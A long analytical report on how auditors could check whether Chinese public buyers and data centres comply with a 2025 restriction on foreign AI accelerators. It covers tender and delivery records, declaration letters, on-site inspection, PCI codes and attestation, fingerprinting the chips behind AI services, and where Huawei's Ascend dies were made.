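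In the bid, the supplier commits to particular products and prices. The Beijing price form has columns for the maker, country of origin, brand and model of each item, but each item is a whole server. A separate form asks for the model of the server's CPU, its ordinary main processor, but has no column for the accelerator. The agency would also reject any bid that lacked a screenshot proving the CPU was on the approved list. It did not require this proof for the accelerator, although the first AI chips had been added to the list seven weeks before the tender came out.

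The test reports attached to a bid are more informative than the forms. To earn points for performance, Beijing's bidders had to supply reports from nationally recognised test laboratories. A laboratory that measured a server's speed would normally have recorded which accelerators were in it, and it has less reason than the supplier to describe them vaguely. An auditor should ask for these reports early because they are unlikely to be published with the award.

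The supplier submits a declaration letter with its bid, stating that its goods meet the domestic product standard. The letter has a special legal status, discussed below.

The buyer and supplier then sign a contract that sets out what the supplier must provide. They may not change the substance of the tender or the winning bid. But the Beijing draft puts the detailed list of goods in an annex, and any later supplementary agreement overrides the contract where the two conflict. An auditor who reads only the main contract could miss an agreed change of accelerator.

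Delivery records come from the factory, the supplier or the carrier. The most useful is the packing list, which the Beijing contract requires in every package. A warehouse worker usually writes the list while looking at the goods, and it sometimes gives serial numbers. It can still be wrong about what is inside a sealed server. A customs declaration, which the importer writes, is evidence that goods entered the country officially. Its absence proves little, because Chinese-made and smuggled accelerators both lack one.

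Invoices show what the supplier charged for and when, but they are poor evidence of delivery because suppliers often bill in advance. In Beijing, the supplier invoices for 30% of the price after signing the contract, before any server has to arrive. It gets another 35% after the equipment passes a quality check, 10% after initial acceptance and the rest once the final accounts are settled. An auditor who finds invoices for 30% therefore can't conclude that 30% of the servers are on site.

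The acceptance report is better evidence that the machines existed. Beijing's procedure has five stages. The buyer checks the model, specification and quantity when the goods arrive. The supplier switches the equipment on and writes a test report. Experts chosen by the buyer or a supervising firm then review the installation. A trial period follows, and final acceptance includes more tests and a project audit. None of these steps clearly requires anyone to look at each accelerator. If 16 servers arrive in intact boxes with the right model name on them, the people signing may assume the specified accelerators are inside.

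Finally, the owner enters the equipment in its asset register. An accountant may record each server as one asset without listing its accelerators. Even a detailed register goes out of date, because a repair can replace an accelerator with one that has a different serial number. Beijing's supplier must provide a three-year manufacturer's warranty and replace failed parts within a day, or within 12 hours for critical equipment. The manufacturer's warranty records are worth requesting because the owner didn't write them and they can explain why a serial number changed.

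### Declaration letters in practice

Under Notice 34, a product counts as domestic at the buying stage once its supplier provides a declaration letter in the proper form. Neither the buyer nor its agent may demand further proof. They must publish the winner's letter with the award, so outsiders can read many of these letters.

The template has fields for each product's name, maker and factory address, the domestic share of its cost, and the key components and processes located in China. For servers, the fields for cost share, components and processes may still be blank.

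首信云技术有限公司's letter declaring two GPU servers domestic is dated two days before the Beijing deadline and matches the three items in that tender. It gives the server models as HuaKun AT3500 G3 and H3C UniServer R4930 G7 but does not mention the accelerators in either. The factory address given for the HuaKun server is a set of rooms on the 24th floor of a building in Chengdu, and the one for the switch is Huawei's headquarters office building in Shenzhen. The supplier seems to have followed the template, which tells suppliers to use the name and address on the maker's business licence, so these addresses are weak evidence of where the machines were built.

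The same supplier promised that products meeting the standard for domestic goods made up 100% of the cost of its bid. Servers that meet this standard may still contain foreign parts.

Other suppliers filled in the form with even less care. 数字广西集团有限公司 (2026), a Guangxi company that supplies government computing, put a slash in every optional field for 67 cloud and AI items. It also declared rack rental and integration services to be domestic products, although the standard applies only to goods. It named the Chinese server company Inspur as the maker of a network card called "CX4", a common abbreviation for ConnectX-4, which is a card from Nvidia's networking business. If the item is a ConnectX-4, the company credited an American-designed product to a Chinese maker, but an auditor would need the full part number to be sure.

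That list also includes switches for connecting AI servers, but no AI servers. The buyer may already own the servers, rent them or be buying them under another contract, so an auditor who finds such switches should ask where the accelerators are.

Some letters have every field completed but give an auditor very little to check. 上海良奥信息技术有限公司 (2026) claimed a domestic cost share of 100% for an HP desktop computer and for a server from the Chinese company xFusion. For both products, it listed "device hardware" as the key component and as the key process. By contrast, 北京浩瀚智宇科技有限公司 (2026) claimed 98% for two desktop models and listed their processors, memory, motherboards and graphics cards among the key components made in China. This letter could be just as wrong, but an inspector could test it by asking who made the processor.

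The declaration reveals little about a server's processors. In a letter, 中移系统集成有限公司 (2026), a China Mobile company supplying a hospital, declared the H3C UniServer R4900 G6 domestic but left the template's placeholder words where the cost share and key components would go. The manufacturer, H3C, says this model uses Intel Xeon processors. Ubuntu's *H3C UniServer R4900 G6*, a page on hardware compatible with the Ubuntu operating system, lists two certified configurations, with the Xeon Platinum 8490H and 8592+.

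The supplier probably broke no rule, since the interim test ignores the processor. The R4900 G6 also isn't evidence about AI chips, because it is mainly a general-purpose server and the certified configurations list only a basic display chip under graphics. But suppliers use the same form for AI servers, so a letter could fail to show Nvidia accelerators just as it fails to show these Intel processors.

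Sometimes the letter contains a contradiction. 河南普实电子科技有限公司 (2026) declared ASUS computers domestic but gave the factory's address as a street in Taipei, outside the mainland's customs territory. Perhaps a mainland factory assembled the computers and the supplier mistakenly gave the address of the brand's head office. Otherwise, the computers don't qualify as domestic. A clerk with no technical knowledge could find contradictions like this by reading the letters.

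### Who may demand more than a signature

The restriction on asking for further proof applies to buyers and their agents. Under Notice 34, finance departments can ask for more when they handle a complaint or carry out a supervisory inspection. In a dispute over where an assembled product was made, its supplier and manufacturer must provide purchase contracts, records of incoming parts and assembly records. In a dispute over cost shares, they must also provide accounting data. The finance department can ask a specialist body to check the evidence.

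The burden of proof is on the supplier. If its documents are missing or inadequate, the product loses the price preference, and the finance department deals with any effect on the award. This helps auditors because a supplier can't win the dispute by keeping poor records. However, such a finding would establish only a failure under Notice 34, not a breach of the 2025 guidance. Inspectors must also keep trade secrets confidential, so the most useful records may never become public.

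Normally, only a dissatisfied competitor complains. In the Beijing tender, suppliers have seven working days to object after they learn of a problem with the documents, the procedure or the result. A company that loses to a bidder with a doubtful declaration has a motive to object, and it may know the equipment well enough to do so convincingly. But if every bidder offers similar foreign chips inside Chinese servers, none of them gains from complaining. State-owned companies buying for themselves often fall outside this system, and an agency enforcing the 2025 guidance would need its own powers to see their records.

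Buyers could partly solve this problem by asking suppliers for the exact accelerator model. The Beijing tender already required them to state the CPU's model, number of cores and clock speed. Notice 34 doesn't appear to prevent such a request, since it neither demands further proof of origin nor favours a brand. It would cost almost nothing and would let an auditor find most openly purchased Nvidia chips from the bid alone. A dishonest supplier could give a false model name, but an inspector could check that claim against the machine.

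The United States also relies on suppliers' statements to enforce a ban on foreign equipment. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 restricts federal purchases of telecoms and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. It also stops agencies from contracting with businesses that use such equipment as a substantial or essential part of their systems. A bidder has to make a "reasonable inquiry" before declaring whether it uses any. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, this means looking for information the bidder already has about who made its equipment, and the definition "excludes the need to include an internal or third-party audit". A bidder can therefore rely on its own records without inspecting its equipment. If it discovers banned equipment during the contract, it has to report the discovery within one business day, a duty that has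 no equivalent in Notice 34.

This approach has let banned products into the US government's main purchasing catalogue. In 2023 the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which runs the catalogue, reported that suppliers had prohibited telecoms items on their price lists. The inspector general concluded that suppliers' own certifications and the agency's automated screening were not enough to keep such items out, and that the agency had done too little about repeat offenders. A reviewer can therefore find such violations by comparing suppliers' declarations with their product lists, without visiting a site. The findings cover only products on offer, so they don't show how much banned equipment agencies installed.

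A second American ban, section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023, restricts federal purchases of electronics containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and the storage-chip maker YMTC. It takes effect on 23 December 2027, and regulators began consulting on the detailed rule in May 2024. Contractors will have to know who made the chips inside products they buy from others. A Chinese auditor would need the same information if Beijing decided that a Taiwanese die makes an accelerator foreign. But the American statute lets contractors reasonably rely on their suppliers' certifications, without independent audits. The ban is still a year away, so there is no record of compliance to learn from.

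### Reconciling an order of 1,024 accelerators

An inspector with access to the full file can compare its documents. Suppose a city orders 128 servers for a new data centre, and each server holds eight accelerator cards from a Chinese brand, for a total of 1,024 cards. The servers are made in China, so there is no customs declaration. The inspector collects the other documents and writes down the quantities they list.

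| Document | Written by | Servers | Accelerators | Where the accelerator figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding approval | City planning agency | Not given | 1,024 | Project plan |
| Tender | Buyer | 128 | 1,024 | Specification, 128 × 8 |
| Bid | Supplier | 128 | 1,024 | Copied from the tender |
| Declaration letter | Supplier | Not given | Not given | Lists only the server model |
| Contract | Buyer and supplier | 128 | 1,024 | Copied from the bid |
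| Packing lists | Server factory | 128 | 896 | Serial number of each card |
| Invoices | Supplier | 128 | Not given | Price per server |
| Acceptance report | Buyer and supplier | 128 | 1,024 | 128 × 8 |
| Asset register | Owner | 128 | 1,024 | 128 × 8 |

Six documents give 1,024 accelerators, while the factory's packing lists give 896. The packing lists are more reliable because only the factory recorded individual cards. The approval, tender, bid and contract describe what people intended to buy, and whoever wrote the acceptance report and the register multiplied the number of servers by eight. According to the packing lists, 112 servers left the factory with eight cards each (112 × 8 = 896) and 16 left with none. The discrepancy is 128 cards, worth 12.8 million yuan at 100,000 yuan each.

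There could be an innocent explanation. The factory may have lost a page of the packing list, or run out of cards and shipped 16 empty servers, which the supplier then filled with identical cards from its own stock. But the supplier could also have fitted Nvidia cards, or the servers could still be empty.

The inspector should first ask the supplier for its purchase records for the 128 cards. If the supplier has an invoice from the Chinese brand with 128 serial numbers, the inspector can ask the brand to confirm the numbers and then look for them in the 16 servers. If the supplier can produce only a trading company's receipt for "computing accessories", the inspector should open the 16 servers straight away. In both cases, as long as the packing lists identify which servers left the factory without cards, the first physical check covers 16 machines instead of 128.

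Comparing serial numbers can also reveal substitutions that don't change the total. Suppose the brand's sales records show 1,024 cards for this order and the inspector finds 1,024 on site, but only 1,016 serial numbers match. Eight listed cards are missing, and eight others are in their place. If the replacements are spread over eight servers and several months, and the warranty records show a repair for each, there is probably nothing wrong. If all eight are in one server and the brand has no record of them, someone may have sold the original cards and installed others.

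This method depends on records from people who had no reason to coordinate. If the supplier typed the packing list, the acceptance report and the first version of the register, all three could agree and still be false. The inspector should give more weight to records obtained directly from the factory, the carrier or the chip brand than to copies in the buyer's file. The method also misses a tenant's own servers, which were never part of the order.

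### What reviews of public records have found

Researchers outside China can't obtain the packing lists, but they can search the published tenders and awards for foreign chips. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, did this in July 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 American-designed chips subject to US export controls, worth 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million). The buyers were in at least six cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing.

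Many of the chips were bought in large orders with many other products. One contract, for a medical AI platform at Peking University's health science centre, was for a single "lot" containing an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server. The description doesn't say which accelerators, if any, the server contains, so a search for accelerator names would miss them.

The stated purpose of a purchase can be just as unhelpful. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, bought four Nvidia A100s for a "refined communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS labels the university's document a tender that had not yet led to an award, so it does not show that the university received any of this hardware.

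C4ADS also found that regional resellers without established licences to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals. The institute's A100s came from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor when C4ADS checked in June 2026. This is a reason to ask where the company got the chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because a reseller could have held stock from before the US restricted the A100 in October 2022.

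In November 2026 Radio Free Asia described a smaller purchase by the Jinan supercomputing centre. The award notice of 17 June listed two products, "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark", evidently Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card and its DGX Spark desktop AI computer. The brand column listed "Yixin", the reseller's own brand, so a search of that column for Nvidia would have found nothing. The notice gave the quantity as "one batch" and didn't specify whether the cards were the standard version, which needs a US export licence for China, or a "D" version made for the Chinese market.

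The price limits how large the batch could have been. The award was worth 148,500 yuan, about $22,000. At the card's US launch price of $2,000, that would buy 11 RTX 5090s with nothing left for DGX Sparks, so the real number of cards was probably in single figures. When a document hides the quantity, an auditor can often get an upper limit by dividing the total price by a low estimate of the unit price.

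These cases suggest that an auditor should follow up when a published award gives the quantity as a "batch" or "lot", pairs the reseller's brand with another company's model name, or omits the model suffix that identifies the version. An award is also worth a closer look if it bundles unrelated equipment at one combined price or if the seller has no known connection to the manufacturer. Honest buyers produce documents like this too, because bundling saves work and clerks leave out suffixes, so the auditor should ask for the itemised list and the reseller's own purchase invoice.

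Neither review tested compliance with the 2025 guidance. C4ADS looked for evasion of US export controls, and about four of the six and a half months it covered were before Reuters reported the guidance. The 56 chips would fill only seven eight-chip servers, and most of the examples look like equipment for a laboratory or a single department. Radio Free Asia investigated whether a centre under US sanctions could still get Nvidia products. Its example dates from after the guidance and involves a public buyer, but a few desktop machines and graphics cards do not amount to a new data-centre project.

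The small numbers are not evidence of good compliance either. Public procurement records leave out many of the largest builders, including private developers and state telecoms companies buying for themselves. Publicity about the ban also gives buyers a reason to stop writing "Nvidia" in public documents. If the number of awards mentioning Nvidia falls after November 2025, buyers may have switched to Chinese accelerators, or they may still be buying Nvidia chips under descriptions like "one batch" of a reseller's own brand. Finding out which would require examining the machines.

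## Identifying the accelerators in a running cluster

An inspector at a data centre first has to decide where the site ends. The owner's list of halls may leave out one that a tenant rents, or a second building across the road. The electricity supply is a better guide, because thousands of accelerators need a lot of power. The inspector can start at the grid connection, follow each main cable to the rooms it feeds, and ask to see all of them. Any room with a fast network link to the cluster is also part of the site, since servers in two buildings can work as one system.

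Next, the inspector asks for the asset register and a map of the network, and takes a dated copy of each before the tour begins. Otherwise the owner could edit the register during the visit to match what the inspector finds. The map should show which machine connects to which port of each network switch. Maps go out of date, so it helps to download the list of active ports from the switches as well.

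### Australia's count of Chinese cameras

Asking for an inventory can turn up equipment that nobody was tracking. In September 2022 James Paterson, an Australian opposition senator, asked the Department of Home Affairs how many cameras, intercoms and access control systems from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua were in government buildings. The department could not answer, according to Paterson (2023), in *Audit*. He told reporters that it knew of some devices in its own offices but not whether other departments had any.

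Paterson then sent written questions through the Senate to every department and agency. By February 2023 the answers had revealed at least 913 devices at 254 sites, the Newcastle Herald reported. InnovationAus' *Govt-wide ban looms for China-linked cameras* reports that the figure includes intercoms and entry systems, though many headlines called the devices cameras.

The Australian departments counted their own equipment, and nobody checked their answers on site. The Department of Defence could not give an exact count and was still examining its buildings, so the true total may have been higher. Australia had no government-wide ban on the devices at the time, so departments had little reason to hide them. The owner of a state-funded data centre in China has more to lose by listing a foreign accelerator. Accelerators are also harder to identify than cameras, because they sit inside closed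 servers rather than on walls where anyone can read the brand.

### Counting and querying the machines

The inspector walks through each hall, counts the racks and servers, and photographs every server's label, which normally gives a brand, model and serial number. At a minute each, 128 servers take a little over two hours. The labels show whether the register lists the right servers, but not which accelerators are inside them.

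An auditor can check which accelerators a server contains in two ways without opening it. The server's operating system can list the devices it detects. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that technicians use to monitor and restart the machine remotely, and it can list them too. The controller usually works even when the server is off, as long as the power cable is connected. If the operating system lists seven accelerators and the controller lists eight, the auditor should open that server. It makes sense to open some others even when the lists agree, and how many depends on how sure the auditor needs to be.

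The last step is to reconcile the results with the register. Suppose an inspector visits the city data centre that ordered 128 servers with 1,024 Chinese accelerators. The inspector counts 131 servers on the walk, and the queries find 1,047 accelerators, 23 more than the register lists. The inspector then sorts the accelerators by model and serial number, and finds that three servers belonging to a tenant hold 24 Nvidia cards and aren't in the register. One registered server holds eight Nvidia cards in place of the Chinese ones, which doesn't change the total. A Chinese card is also missing from the list for its server, which reduces the excess from 24 to 23.

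The missing card may be installed but undetected because of a fault. Huawei Cloud's *What Can I Do If There Is an Abnormal Pod* (2025) describes a fault in which the connection to an Ascend device fails. The server then counts fewer accelerators than it contains, and the device's driver can't report the problem. Opening the server would show whether the card is there. The eight substituted cards are a likely breach unless the owner has an exemption, and so are the tenant's 24 if the rule covers tenants' equipment.

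### What a PCI code and a vendor tool show

Most accelerators connect to the rest of the server through PCI Express, the usual connection for add-in hardware. Every PCI Express device has a 16-bit vendor code and a 16-bit device code. The PCI SIG, an industry body, assigns the vendor code, and the vendor chooses the device code, according to *pci.ids*, the PCI Utilities documentation for a public list of these codes. Nvidia's vendor code is 10de and Huawei's is 19e5, so an inspector can tell their devices apart without software from either company.

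The device supplies only the numbers, and the operating system has to look up the model name in a list. Nvidia's drivers contain separate entries for models such as the H20, H200 and A800. But the list on a given server may be out of date. Mageia, a version of Linux, was still adding entries for the H20 and H200 in December 2025. An inspector should bring a current list and record the raw numbers.

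Another code identifies the card or other assembly that holds the chip, and it can belong to a different company. An inspector who read only this code might record an Nvidia chip under a server maker's name. None of the codes shows which factory made the die.

The chip makers' own tools, such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi, give more detail. According to Nvidia's manual, nvidia-smi displays the product name, the board's part number and a serial number that matches the one printed on the board, so an inspector who opens the server can compare the two serial numbers. It also displays a second permanent identifier, the UUID, which is not on any label. On some systems it also gives the chassis serial number, which helps to show whether someone has moved a card from one server to another.

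Huawei's ascend-dmi tool is similar. Huawei's *Real-Time Device Status* lists the tool's output fields, which include the card's manufacturer and serial number, the chip's name, an identifier for the die, and the rated and current power. Users without full administrator rights get an "access denied" message for some of these. Some also appear as "Unknown" inside a container, an isolated software environment that shares the server's operating system with others. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Inference Card User Guide (Model 3010)* says that another tool, npu-smi, can't read the product name or serial number from a container or a virtual machine. Cloud customers usually work in one of these, so a blank serial number on a customer's screen isn't suspicious, and an inspector needs administrator access to the server itself.

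Inspectors also have to agree on what counts as one accelerator. In the Atlas 300I guide's example, a server has two cards with four chips each. *Ascend to Science* (2026), which tested Huawei's chips on scientific calculations, describes a standard Ascend 910C server as having four packaged chips containing eight dies in total. A register that lists four accelerators could then be correct even though a tool displays eight devices. An administrator can also divide one of Nvidia's newer chips into several virtual devices, so a tool can display more devices than there are chips. Counting serial numbers avoids some of these errors, but several chips on one board may share a serial number, according to Nvidia's manual. The best record counts cards, packaged chips and dies separately.

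### Firmware and attestation

Anyone with full control of a server can make its software report false PCI codes, model names and serial numbers for its accelerators, so a screenshot from the owner is little better as evidence than a line in the asset register. An inspector who starts the server from their own storage device and runs their own copy of the tools is harder to fool, although those tools still read the card through the server's built-in software.

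Firmware, the software stored on the card, provides some further evidence. Nvidia's tool displays the firmware version, which should be one that the maker issued for that model. Nvidia's data-centre chips have authenticated their firmware since the V100, so an owner can't easily replace it with an altered version, although the displayed version number can still be false.

Attestation addresses this with cryptography. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it, together with measurements of its firmware, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. Because the number is new each time, an owner can't replay an old answer. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* shows that the result includes the random number and an overall pass or fail.

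According to Nvidia, a pass shows that the device that responded is a genuine Nvidia device running authentic firmware. It doesn't show that the device is in the server being inspected, so the inspector has to match the reported identity to the physical card, ideally by opening the case.

Attestation has a bigger drawback for an auditor enforcing a ban on Nvidia chips. It proves well that an Nvidia chip is present, but an owner who is hiding one has no reason to let it respond to the check. The inspector would rather have proof that each accelerator on the register is a genuine Chinese one. Huawei's device-status manual lists no field for a signed proof of this kind. Beijing could ask for one when it assesses chips for the approved list. Inspectors could then check thousands of domestic accelerators automatically and open only the servers that failed.

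Older Nvidia chips can't provide such proof either. The company introduced the necessary hardware with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. The A100 and A800, which Chinese public bodies have also sought, belong to the previous generation.

The checking also depends on Nvidia. All the certificates on its separate security chips lead back to its own root certificate, and it doesn't support alternatives, according to NVIDIA (2025). Outside verifiers may also rely on the company. Intel's verification service, for example, forwards evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia's servers. A Chinese inspector with a saved copy of the root certificate could probably still check a signature offline, which is enough to identify the maker. Nvidia's online services would matter more for checking whether the firmware was current or the company had revoked a certificate.

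| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Asset register and network map | Owner | What the owner admits to having |
| PCI codes or tool output from the owner's staff | Owner | What the owner's software displays |
| The same readings, taken with the inspector's software | Mostly the inspector | Which models are in the servers queried |
| Attestation | Chip maker, through its keys | That a genuine device from that maker answered |
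| Sight of the card | Inspector | Which boards are in the servers opened |

For most purposes, looking at the card itself provides the strongest evidence. Its labels can be false, but the shape of the board, the connectors and the layout of the parts are much harder to imitate, and an inspector can compare them with photographs of a genuine card. The inspector usually doesn't need to remove the heat sink that covers the chip. Removing it takes longer and risks damage, so it makes sense only if the board looks wrong.

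A maker's sales records can add to this evidence. Beijing can require Huawei to check serial numbers for an inspector, but Nvidia has no such duty and would gain nothing by helping China to remove its products. Nvidia also may not know who last bought a chip that passed through several resellers. An inspector can recognise an H200 without Nvidia's help, but might need that help to find out when the chip was sold, and without the date it is hard to test an owner's claim to have bought it before the 2025 guidance.

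### Clues from software, speed and power

When an inspector can't reach the card, the software installed on the server may suggest what it is. Huawei names its driver packages after families of hardware. For example, Huawei's *Installing the NPU driver (Online Installation Using Yum)* uses different packages for the Ascend 910B and the older 910. Programs for Ascend chips use software called CANN, while programs for Nvidia chips use CUDA. A CUDA installation on a server that supposedly contains only Ascend cards is a reason to look inside.

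Finding a foreign chip's software on a server is weak evidence on its own that the server has used the chip, because technicians often copy one standard set of software to every server. Old system logs may be more useful because they often record the devices a server detected each time it started, including cards since removed. But the owner controls the logs and may have deleted them.

A speed test can expose a false register entry but can't confirm a correct one, because an owner can slow down an accelerator but can't make it exceed its design limits. If a card registered as an Ascend 910B runs a standard calculation at twice that chip's maximum speed, the register must be wrong. A result within the limit could come from a 910B or from a faster chip running slowly. Huawei Cloud (2025) warns that these tests affect training and inference, and tells users to make sure that no services are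 running first.

Electricity use mainly helps auditors find machines that aren't on the register. Suppose the 128 registered servers can draw at most 6 kilowatts each, or 768 kilowatts in all. If the meter for the computing halls shows a steady 1,100 kilowatts, not counting cooling, at least 332 kilowatts must be going to other equipment. Storage and network switches may use some of that, but it would be enough for 55 more servers of the same kind. The grid company's meter is better evidence than the accelerators' own power readings, because the owner has less control over it. A low reading doesn't rule out unregistered machines, since they use almost no power when switched off.

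### Inferring the chip from a model's answers

A customer who rents computing power over the internet can't visit the machines or read their codes, but an AI model's answers contain small traces of the hardware that produced them.

The traces come from rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose it rounds to whole numbers and adds 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Adding the first two gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, and adding 0.5 gives 101.5, which rounds to 102. If it starts with 0.4 and 0.5 instead, it gets 0.9, which rounds to 1, and adding 100.4 gives 101.4, which rounds to 101. Accelerators differ in how they order and round such sums, and a language model performs billions of them for each word.

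Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, turned this into a method for identifying the chips behind an AI service. They asked a language model for random words on several known systems and recorded the numerical scores it gave to possible next words. They then trained a classifier to recognise each system from the pattern of digits in those scores.

In the main test, the classifier had to choose among 18 combinations of three Nvidia chips, two number formats (BF16 and FP16) and three versions of the software for a key calculation. With 256 requests, it was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no mistakes on the BF16 combinations, but its accuracy on each FP16 combination was between 64% and 74%.

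Enforcing a ban on foreign chips requires only the easier task of telling makers apart. Zhang and colleagues also tested chips from Amazon, AMD and Nvidia, each with two number formats, and got an average accuracy of 96.4%. That would still be too low to punish anyone on this evidence alone. Some of the errors may have mixed up number formats on the same chip, but even if only half mixed up makers, a check of 1,000 honest services would wrongly flag about 18.

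These results also depend on knowing which model the service runs. Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on language models it had not seen, but only for whether it could recognise the number format. Its accuracy ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. The tester also needs to match the service's batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. In tests on image models, the method could not distinguish between two similar Nvidia chips. A provider can also hide the pattern by adding random noise.

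Many commercial services don't reveal the numerical scores. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) therefore uses only the text of the replies, with prompts chosen so that a tiny numerical difference could change the answer. One was a yes-or-no question about whether England lost a game at the 1966 World Cup. The same model gave "yes" a probability of 38% on a system with an Nvidia A100 and 56% on one with an H100, although the systems also ran different software.

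The researchers built 30 systems using three Nvidia chips, the H100, A100 and L4. When the model always output its most likely next word, they identified the chip every time, and 113 prompts were enough to identify both the chip and the main software. Most chat services add some randomness to vary their replies. With randomness added, average accuracy for the chip fell to between 58% and 78%, depending on the amount, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was close to guessing when the classifier had been trained on a different amount of randomness than the service used.

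An inspector using either method needs reference systems with the chips in question, which could be awkward for a country that bans them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program that reproduces the calculations of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor, so an inspector could work out what an H100 would have output without having one. Cankaya also found that different cards of the same Nvidia model gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the software and other conditions were the same.

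The same program shows that other hardware can produce the same digits, so a match can't prove that a particular chip was there. Imitating a chip this way would presumably be far too slow for a busy service, but a provider would only need to fake the answers to a test. More ordinary software may also weaken the method. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tests software meant to make the A100, L40S and H100 give the same answers, mainly so that researchers can reproduce each other's results.

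None of the three identification studies included a Huawei chip, but there is some reason to expect that one would stand out. Wen, Ma and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) compared AI models on hardware from five makers and found that outputs differed more than 5% of the time on Huawei's and Apple's platforms. However, they were looking for software faults and did not try to identify the chip from the output.

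If someone does test the method on Ascend chips, it would be most useful to public bodies that rent computing under contracts requiring domestic accelerators. These customers could send test prompts at random times and ask for an inspection if the answers looked like an Nvidia chip's. The test would not cover other machines in the building, and a provider that recognised the prompts could send them to an Ascend server and use Nvidia servers for everything else.

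### Access to the site

Physical inspection interrupts work because technicians normally have to stop a server's jobs and shut it down before opening it. If the server is one of 100 training a single model, the whole run may have to stop and restart from its last saved state. Nvidia's tool has a "drain" setting that stops a chip from taking on new work before a shutdown, which makes the process more orderly but no faster. At half an hour per server, opening the 16 doubtful servers from the city's order would take eight hours, and opening all 128 would take 64 hours. Inspecting during planned maintenance is less disruptive, but the owner knows the date in advance.

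Tenants may worry that an inspector will see their data. The names of running programs and files can reveal what a company is working on, but an inspector looking for accelerators doesn't need them. The management controller can often list the hardware without anyone logging in to the tenant's operating system. Where that isn't enough, the data centre's owner may be unable to run the full set of queries, because a tenant who rents whole servers may be the only one with the administrator password. Leases at state-funded sites could require tenants to permit hardware queries and to let an inspector open the server case while they watch.

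Military and intelligence sites may refuse outside inspectors. RNZ reported that after the Australian camera count, the defence minister said the department was assessing all its surveillance technology and would remove any of the devices it found, so in effect the department was checking itself. A Chinese ministry could do slightly better by using security-cleared inspectors from a different department, who would report only the number of accelerators of each model, though the agency enforcing the ban would still have to trust those numbers.

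Owners may also switch off foreign machines or move them before a visit. A server that is off won't appear in most network queries, but the inspector will still find it when walking through the halls. A removed server may leave an empty rack space with power cables hanging beside it, or a network port that was active until the day before. The drop in electricity use is harder to hide. If the halls drew 1,100 kilowatts on Monday and 770 on Wednesday, the inspector should ask what the owner switched off or removed in between.

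Giving an owner short notice of an inspection makes it much harder to remove servers with banned chips beforehand. A server with eight accelerators often weighs over 100 kilograms, so taking away 50 servers requires a crew and a truck. An owner with several data centres could move the servers to one that inspectors have already visited. To counter this, inspectors can visit all of the owner's sites on the same day, or put numbered seals on the servers they have counted and return without warning to look for servers without seals.

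## Tracing where a chip's parts were made

An inspector who finds a genuine Huawei Ascend 910C in a server knows that Huawei designed it, but not which factory made its dies or who supplied its memory, because Huawei has used different factories and memory suppliers for chips with the same model name. This matters if Beijing's test of origin depends on more than the designer's nationality.

### Several factories behind one model name

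The die in Huawei's original Ascend 910 came from Taiwan. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells its findings, identifies the manufacturing process as TSMC's N7+ in its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US export controls.

The next version, the 910B, looked like a Chinese-made replacement. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the two dies and attributed the newer one, which had fewer cores, to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The photographs were good evidence that the design was new, but weaker evidence that SMIC had made it, because Huawei could have had the same design made elsewhere.

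In October 2024, news outlets reported that TechInsights had taken apart a 910B and found a TSMC die. TSMC responded by repeating that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the US tightened its rules in 2020 (The Korea Times, 2024).

TSMC's statement could be true if another company placed the order and hid the real customer. The research group Epoch AI says that in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers this way through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Huawei's denial is harder to reconcile with the teardown, unless Huawei meant only orders in its own name.

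The 910C puts two 910B dies in one package. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the chip. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the dies. The memory was an older generation of HBM. It came from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another, according to Investing.com's *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025). These few samples show that some 910Cs contain such parts, but not what share of them do.

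Beijing's approval of the Ascend 910 as a model therefore doesn't show where any one unit's parts were made. Li gives the entry on the approved list only as "Ascend 910", which, read literally, covers even the original version, whose die TSMC made.

### How many TSMC-made dies Huawei obtained

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported that government officials had told it TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies and Huawei now had all of them. That would be enough for 1 million 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. About 75% of the chips survive packaging, according to an industry estimate in the CSIS study relayed by TrendForce, which would leave 750,000 working 910Cs.

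The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the number of dies at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That is consistent with CSIS's estimate of "more than 2 million", but the 900,000 dies between the two figures would make another 450,000 910Cs before packaging losses. CSIS relied on unnamed officials and SemiAnalysis on its own production data, so outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is closer.

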